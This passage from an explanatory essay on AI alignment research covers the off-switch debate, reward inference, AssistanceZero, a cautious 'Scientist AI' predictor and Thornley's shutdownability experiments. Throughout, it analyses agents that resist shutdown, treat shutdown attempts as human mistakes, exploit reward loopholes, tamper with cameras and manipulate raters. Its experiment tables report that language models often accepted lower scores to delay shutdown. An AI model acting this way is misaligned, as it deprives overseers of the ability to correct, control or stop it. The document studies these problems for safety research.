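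Russell's other reply is that continuing to observe is an action, and an agent that isn't sure observing is harmless should ask permission. If observing is guaranteed to be harmless, he sees no problem. In Yudkowsky's example, though, the agent has no doubt that staying on is better, because staying on scores 0.95 under both remaining candidates and shutdown scores 0.6. It will therefore treat any attempt to shut it down as a human mistake.

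A broader prior can change this. Suppose the agent considers a fourth candidate, under which resisting shutdown is very harmful and scores −10, while shutdown still scores 0.6. The agent will shut down if it gives this candidate a probability above about 3.2%. Suppose it starts by giving the candidate a probability of 1%, and programmers are ten times as likely to approach the button when the candidate is right. Their approach raises the probability to about 9%, so the agent lets them press the button.

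Russell's reply works only if the harm comes from resisting itself. If the harm came from a later action, the agent could disable the switch, discover that the fourth candidate was right and avoid that action. The reply therefore requires a prior that includes the right reasons for not resisting and a designer model that lets the agent recognise them.

Alexander declines to pick a winner, but says the dispute seems to depend on whether the agent could end up with a wrong model of human utility that nobody can correct. It could if its designer habitually writes the wrong proxy. This doesn't establish Yudkowsky's stronger claim that every learning rule people can now state would destroy everything of value. That claim requires an argument about how large the errors are, which the three-candidate example doesn't provide.

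### What could keep an agent deferential?

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell proposed a way to keep an agent from ruling out the truth. As Shah summarises it, the agent would give no hypothesis a probability of zero. It would begin with fairly simple hypotheses and add others when these explained the data badly. In the limit it might use a universal prior, which gives some weight to every hypothesis a computer program can express. Shah thinks this could work in principle, but doubts that it is computationally feasible and isn't sure how it would handle preferences that change over time.

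A misspecified designer model is a further difficulty for this plan, because adding rewards doesn't correct it. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an agent can't learn the designer model from behaviour alone. If the agent's starting assumptions are wrong, full updating will not remove the error.

Alex Turner, who had spent two summers at CHAI, reviewed the book in *Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"*. He says losing deference may be fine if the agent can recover people's true preferences, but worries that the approach depends on getting each of a series of components right enough. He prefers an agent that estimates how a person would rate each possible action after long thought, then takes the one with the highest expected rating. He expects errors in those estimates to make the agent less useful, but not to turn it against people.

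Fully updated deference is a strong objection to using reward uncertainty as a backup for value learning. Designers want a backup in case the agent learns the wrong values, but its uncertainty is likely to fail in that same case. The objection is weaker if uncertainty is only a temporary measure. An agent that still has a lot to learn, and too little time to learn it alone, can have good reason to defer. Designers could replace it before that changes, provided research on human error kept up with agents' abilities.

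Full updating could also strengthen deference if the agent learns that people want it to obey shutdown requests, whatever else they want. In the six-option example, a penalty of more than 0.35 for resisting would rank the sixth option below shutdown, and the agent would have no reason to change that ranking as it became more certain. This works only if the reward includes a feature for whether people remain in control and the agent infers that feature's weight correctly.

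Designers could instead try to produce deference directly. *The Veto Variable* discusses Paul Christiano's suggestion that training which rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown could make corrigibility stable. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result applies only to an agent that already tries to maximise a person's utility. It proposes a way to modify any goal so that the agent accepts shutdown and neither prevents nor causes the button press. This method doesn't rely on the agent being uncertain about what people want, so it would not stop working merely because the agent had learned all it could.

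## Could reward inference align agents far more capable than their designers?

Losing deference would do little harm if the agent had learned the right reward, but that reward may be harder to infer when the agent is far more capable than its designer. The designer in Lavaland could at least recognise good behaviour, whereas a designer may not be able to judge a plan for a power grid from an agent that understands the grid much better than she does. Nobody has tested reward inference on such an agent, so the case on each side rests on general arguments and experiments in small environments.

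### Improving on a person requires a model of her mistakes

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Paul Christiano sets aside the practical difficulties by supposing that an agent has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The agent only has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants, and Christiano considers even this problem wide open.

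The agent can copy her using only the table, but to do better than her, it must decide which of her actions are mistakes. Suppose she takes a dirt route on 73% of days and a grass route on the rest. She may prefer dirt and sometimes take grass by mistake, so the agent should always take dirt. Or she may like variety, so the agent should mix the routes as she does. Both explanations fit the table, so the agent can't choose between them from the table alone.

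Predicting the designer's behaviour more accurately only makes the agent better at imitating her. Christiano calls the error model "the main affair", because it specifies which parts of her behaviour the agent should discard. He thinks a model of human imperfections is probably no easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour. Ordinary machine learning can't supply a model of these imperfections either, because it selects models for accuracy. Armstrong and Mindermann's result about rewards and planners gives this argument a formal basis.

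Christiano accepts that reward inference works in narrow domains, where people are roughly rational and a simple error model is roughly right. In one example, described by Astral Codex Ten, researchers built a model of helicopter flight with a few unknown parameters and used IRL to estimate them from a skilled pilot's flying. Christiano thinks this could also work for driving between two places, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

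Better error models could widen that range. Tan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, treat people as planners who search a limited distance ahead, act, and then plan again. Such a planner can make a plan that fails because she didn't think far enough ahead, so an agent can infer her goal even from a failed plan. An agent that searched further could find a better plan for reaching that goal. But this model covers only mistakes that come from limited planning, so it wouldn't reveal that a smoker in denial doesn't really value smoking.

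Russell replies that designers need only a method for learning preferences, not a list of them. He compares this to writing down an algorithm for square roots instead of guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agrees that a correct learning rule is almost certainly much simpler than human preferences themselves, but doubts that anyone knows one. The comparison also makes the problem look easier than it is, because anyone can check a square root by squaring it, but nobody has a comparable check for an inferred reward.

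The objection is weaker when an agent is better than people only because it has more information or calculates faster. A navigation system with data on a traffic jam can improve on a driver's route without a model of her irrationality. It only has to account for the fact that she hadn't heard about the jam.

### Harder search finds the errors

A more capable agent can also do more damage with the same inferred reward. Suppose an agent considers some number of plans and picks the one with the highest inferred reward. For nearly all plans, the inferred reward is correct, and these rewards are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. But one plan in 10,000 exploits a loophole, and its inferred reward is 10 when its true reward is −50.

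| Plans the agent considers | Chance that it finds a loophole | Average true value of its choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1% | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 10% | −1.8 |
| 10,000 | 63% | −30 |
| 100,000 | More than 99.99% | −50 |

The inferred reward is correct for 99.99% of plans in every row. A designer who compared the two weakest agents in a few dozen tests would probably see only that more search gave better results.

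Not every error behaves like this. Suppose instead that each plan's inferred reward has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5, independent of the plan's true value. On average, the chosen plan's true value is then 80% of its apparent value, and its true value keeps rising with more search, from 1.4 with 10 plans to 3.9 with 100,000. The danger therefore comes from errors that make a few plans look far better than any correctly valued plan, as a missing lava penalty can.

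Skalse and Abate's work on the STARC distance supports part of the argument by showing that a very wrong reward always makes some harmful change look like an improvement. Whether an agent finds that change depends on where and how hard it searches. The over-optimisation that Coste and colleagues observed is evidence that, on a small scale, agents can find such changes.

Worst-case planning offers some protection, provided some of the agent's candidate rewards penalise the loophole. Designers could also restrict the search, for example by having the agent pick at random from the best-scoring 1% of its plans. About 1% of those would exploit the loophole, however many plans the agent considered, and the average true value would be about 2.1. But the agent would give up most of the benefit of searching more, and a 1% chance would still be too high if exploiting the loophole were catastrophic.

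### When the agent doesn't share the designer's concepts

IRD assumes that the agent's features include the ones the designer used. A capable agent may instead learn its own features, none of which exactly matches the designer's concept of grass. It might have separate features for green surfaces, living plants and maintained lawns. These could all cover the same areas of the training map but differ on artificial turf, which is green but not alive.

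In the exchange that Astral Codex Ten published, Yudkowsky says that people can train systems to pursue simple goals about sensor readings or about an environment the programmers fully understand. He argues that they don't know how to specify a goal about the objects that cause the readings. For instance, a programmer can reward webcam images that look like paperclips, but doesn't know how to direct the system towards actual paperclips.

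*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a similar problem. Developers train a model to predict what cameras will show, then search for actions whose predicted footage looks good. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The model's internal state may contain the information that the footage is false, but the developers would need a reliable way to extract it.

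Reward inference can make an agent confident in the wrong concept. Suppose a designer who wants good outcomes judges 1,000 scenes from camera images, three of which are misleading. The agent considers two possibilities, that she wants good images or that she wants good outcomes, and assumes that she misjudges 1% of scenes at random. Her judgements fit the first possibility in all 1,000 scenes and the second in only 997. The agent therefore puts the odds that she wants good images at 99³ to 1, or about 970,000 to 1.

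A better designer model would prevent this. If the agent models her as having seen only the images, both possibilities predict the same judgements and the odds don't change. The agent can then look for plans that do well under both, as the Lavaland robot did when its two sensors disagreed. Tampering with the cameras would do badly, because it improves only the images.

For reward inference to align an agent far more capable than its designer, the agent must have a concept close enough to what the designer means by a good outcome. Yudkowsky allows that training might work if people could recognise paperclips perfectly and label enough examples, the system could not fool or harm them, and later situations resembled those in training. These conditions become harder to meet as agents become more capable.

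### An agent that can shape its own evidence

A capable agent may be able to influence the orders and answers it is supposed to learn from. In RLHF, a model can gain from misleading raters because training rewards it for their approval. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) argues that assistance games remove this incentive because the agent's success depends on what the person really wants.

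Suppose an agent is 50% sure that its designer wants it to cross the grass, and it could talk her into saying yes even if she doesn't want that. An agent that maximised approval would talk her into it. If an agent in an assistance game did the same and understood its own influence, it would learn nothing from her answer and would still be 50% sure, so it would do better to ask neutrally. In general, a Bayesian agent can't expect new evidence to move its beliefs in a direction it has chosen in advance.

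This protection depends on the agent's model of its own influence. Suppose it doesn't realise that its wording sways her, and believes she answers correctly 88% of the time. It will then take the same yes to mean the odds are about 7 to 1 that she wants it to cross. The agent has created false evidence without trying to persuade her. A more capable agent might understand its influence better, but it would also have more ways to influence people, including some for which nobody has data.

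The agent might change what a person wants, not just what she says. Assistance games usually exclude this by assuming her goal is fixed from the start. But an agent could make her content with an outcome that is easy to provide. Whether this counts as helping her depends on whether the agent should serve her old preferences or her new ones, and the agent can't determine that from her behaviour alone.

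A small change to the reward can bring back bad incentives. Laidlaw and colleagues trained one assistant only on the reward from its own actions, because the shared reward was too noisy. They warn that this assistant may have an incentive to stop a person from acting so that it can take the same actions itself.

### Where would the posterior go in a trained network?

Developers build today's leading systems by adjusting the weights of a neural network until it performs well in training. Astral Codex Ten points out that this process has no natural place for a posterior over rewards. Yudkowsky says that nobody knows how to give a trained system even a very simple uncertain goal, such as making staples if snow is purple and paperclips otherwise.

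Russell objects that this applies only to systems that rely wholly on deep learning. AlphaZero, which plays Go and chess, combines a trained network with conventional search through possible moves. Future systems might also combine learned and programmed parts, perhaps for safety. Yudkowsky replies that such hybrids seem to pursue simple goals in well-defined environments, but that no one knows whether this would hold for a generally intelligent system.

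### An assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

Russell argues that assistance games could be the core of a solution to controlling superintelligent AI. In such a game, an agent with an outdated instruction has a reason to change course when people object. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a babysitting robot that takes children to the park every Saturday. One week the park is on fire and their mother blocks the door. A robot that only follows its program keeps trying to leave, but one that is trying to learn what she wants takes her behaviour as evidence and stays.

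Earlier experiments with assistance games used fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Russell and colleagues built a much larger game based on Minecraft, in which a person builds a house out of blocks from a plan that the assistant can't see. Each of the building area's 1,100 positions can be empty or hold one of nine kinds of block. Placing or removing a block correctly earns +1, and doing so incorrectly earns −1.

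PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Even the best version built only 7% of the house.

AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from acting on it. It extends AlphaZero with a network that produces four outputs:

- probabilities for the assistant's next action
- an estimate of the total reward still to come
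- probabilities for which block belongs in each position
- probabilities for what the person will do next

The assistant uses the last two to simulate the possible results of each action, then searches for the best one. With a simulated person, it built 27% of the house and reduced the person's building actions from 200 to 158. It did equally well when the researchers turned off the search after training, so the network had learned most of what the search provided.

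The researchers also needed a model of how people build. They recorded 18 sessions with five people and compared eight models. A model trained with PPO and a bonus for randomness, which approximates the Boltzmann model, was the worst predictor of people's actions. It completed 79% of a house in three minutes, compared with 25% for people. Models that only imitated people predicted well but built too slowly, because their small errors accumulated. The researchers chose a model that combined imitation with planning, which predicted nearly as well and built at about the same speed as people.

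In the final test, participants built a house alone and with each of three assistants. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that imitated a human expert and 4.0 for the expert. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. When someone removed one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero often removed similar ones without further instruction.

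This is good evidence that a trained network can represent uncertainty about a very large number of goals and use it to help real people, which partly answers the objection that a posterior has no place in a trained network. The evidence on the other objections is much weaker. Each participant wanted to build a house the researchers had chosen, so the assistant didn't have to separate confused wishes from mistakes. The researchers defined the reward over blocks, in an environment they fully understood, so the assistant faced no mismatch of concepts. The assistant was also less helpful than a human expert, so the study can't show what happens when an assistant searches far beyond what people can judge.

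Laidlaw and colleagues propose a version for language models, which they haven't tested. The assistant would try to help a simulated user with a task, but it couldn't see the task directly. A second language model would judge the conversation against the full task description. The assistant would gain nothing by fooling only the user, and it would have a reason to ask questions. But training would reward it for fooling the judge, so the danger from harder search would remain. In programming tasks, hidden tests could replace the judge, which would give the assistant a reason to fix bugs the user hadn't noticed.

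### A cautious predictor

Another approach is to build a system that predicts the consequences of actions but doesn't act. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" with two parts. A world model forms theories to explain observations, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. Both would be Bayesian, giving more weight to theories that are simple and fit the data. The aim is to consider several explanations instead of becoming confident in one that may be wrong.

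An example with invented numbers shows how this could make another agent safer. Suppose a predictor considers three theories of how a plan would work out.

| Theory | Posterior | Chance of serious harm under the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 90% | 0.1% |
| Less familiar | 9% | 1% |
| Unusual | 1% | 60% |

The average chance of harm is 0.78%, which might seem acceptable. A more cautious rule would reject the plan because a theory that still has a 1% probability puts the chance of harm above 50%. This resembles worst-case planning in Lavaland, but here the uncertainty is about consequences as well as rewards.

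Such a predictor could avoid some of the goal-inference problem. Whether a plan will release chlorine into a building is a factual question, and answering it doesn't require a theory of anyone's biases. But using the predictor to infer what the designer really wants would bring the problem back, because a preference for simple explanations doesn't distinguish the designer's wants from the designer's mistakes. The predictor also has to classify the same outcomes as "serious harm" that people would.

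A predictor without goals would have no motive to influence its evidence or search for loopholes. However, an agent that submitted many plans for approval could find one that the predictor wrongly considered safe. The proposal also requires a network that approximates a posterior over an enormous range of theories, and its caution depends on how good that approximation is.

### Agents with no preference about when they stop

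In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Elliott Thornley (2025) proposes a way to keep agents from resisting shutdown even if they have learned the wrong reward. He considers it a third line of defence, after training agents to do what people want and training them not to resist shutdown. He argues that the first two depend on complicated human preferences. For instance, an agent that keeps its user satisfied and one that manipulates her may both avoid being switched off, but only the second is resisting shutdown.

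Thornley instead proposes a condition called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. The agent may prefer one run to another of the same length, but it has no preference between runs of different lengths. In his terms, an agent prefers an option if it always chooses it, and has no preference if it chooses at random.

Thornley compares a POST agent to someone who chooses at random between pistachio and mint ice cream. She may still choose at random when the mint comes with chocolate chips, although she always prefers mint with chips to plain mint. Similarly, no improvement to a longer run, however large, makes a POST agent prefer it to a shorter one. In the utility indifference that Carey studied, by contrast, a slight advantage on one side was enough to break the tie.

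Thornley proves that POST and some further conditions imply that an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of different run lengths. It acts as if it were certain that it couldn't affect when shutdown happens. This holds even if the agent wants only paperclips. It would make as many as it could in each possible length of run, but wouldn't give up any of them to make a longer run more likely.

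To train this behaviour, researchers have an agent repeat a task many times and reduce its reward when it keeps choosing the same run length. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate between lengths and has to choose at random. *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (Thornley and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on simple agents in grid worlds, and *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) later applied it to neural networks and language models.

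The neural-network agents learned to choose between run lengths fairly randomly in new grid worlds. They also collected 11% to 17% more of the reward available for the length they chose than ordinary agents did. The first results for language models, published in April 2026, were less reliable. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* explains in an October 2026 update that the order of the answer options partly produced those results. The researchers repeated the tests with larger models and put the options in random order.

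The most relevant test let a model accept lower scores to delay its shutdown. In one example, a model is writing a case brief and has a 65% chance of an early shutdown, with a score of 3, and a 35% chance of a late one, with a score of 9. It can spend time on a script to raise the chance of a late shutdown to 75%, but this lowers the scores to 1 and 7. The expected score rises from 5.1 to 5.5, but the work is worse at either shutdown time, so a model that satisfied Thornley's condition would decline. The table shows how often the models accepted such trades, including on a later test where the gain was small.

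| Model | Ordinary training | Thornley's method | Ordinary training, small gain | Thornley's method, small gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

The method had a real effect, and the models had trained only on direct choices between run lengths, not on gambles like these. But on the main test, all four models still gave something up to delay shutdown in about two thirds or more of their answers. They were also answering written questions about imaginary shutdowns, so the results don't show how a capable agent would behave if it could prevent a real one.

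Thorstad argues that ignoring how one's actions affect run length leads to bad decisions. He compares it to arguing against paying taxes on the grounds that you would be better off not paying whether or not you end up in jail, which overlooks that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley argues that agents trained to reason this way can still be useful, but the 2026 experiments measured performance only for the run length each agent chose, so they don't settle the disagreement.

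Thornley's approach avoids much of the difficulty of reward inference when the aim is only to keep shutdown possible. Developers can observe how long a run lasts, so they don't need a model of human error to reward the right behaviour. They can train a neural network to meet the condition without giving it a posterior over rewards. The condition allows the agent's other preferences to be wrong, so an inference error needn't make the agent resist shutdown. But an agent with the wrong goal could still mislead people for other reasons and do harm before they decide to switch it off.

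The researchers acknowledge that making the condition robust might be as hard as aligning the agent with human preferences. They expect it to be easier because the condition is simple and they can reward it accurately, but they haven't yet compared the two. The condition also doesn't prevent an agent from creating other agents. One of the researchers, replying to a reader of the update, says that such an agent would create others if this helped enough at every run length. Hiding them to avoid early shutdown wouldn't be worthwhile for the agent, so people would probably notice them.
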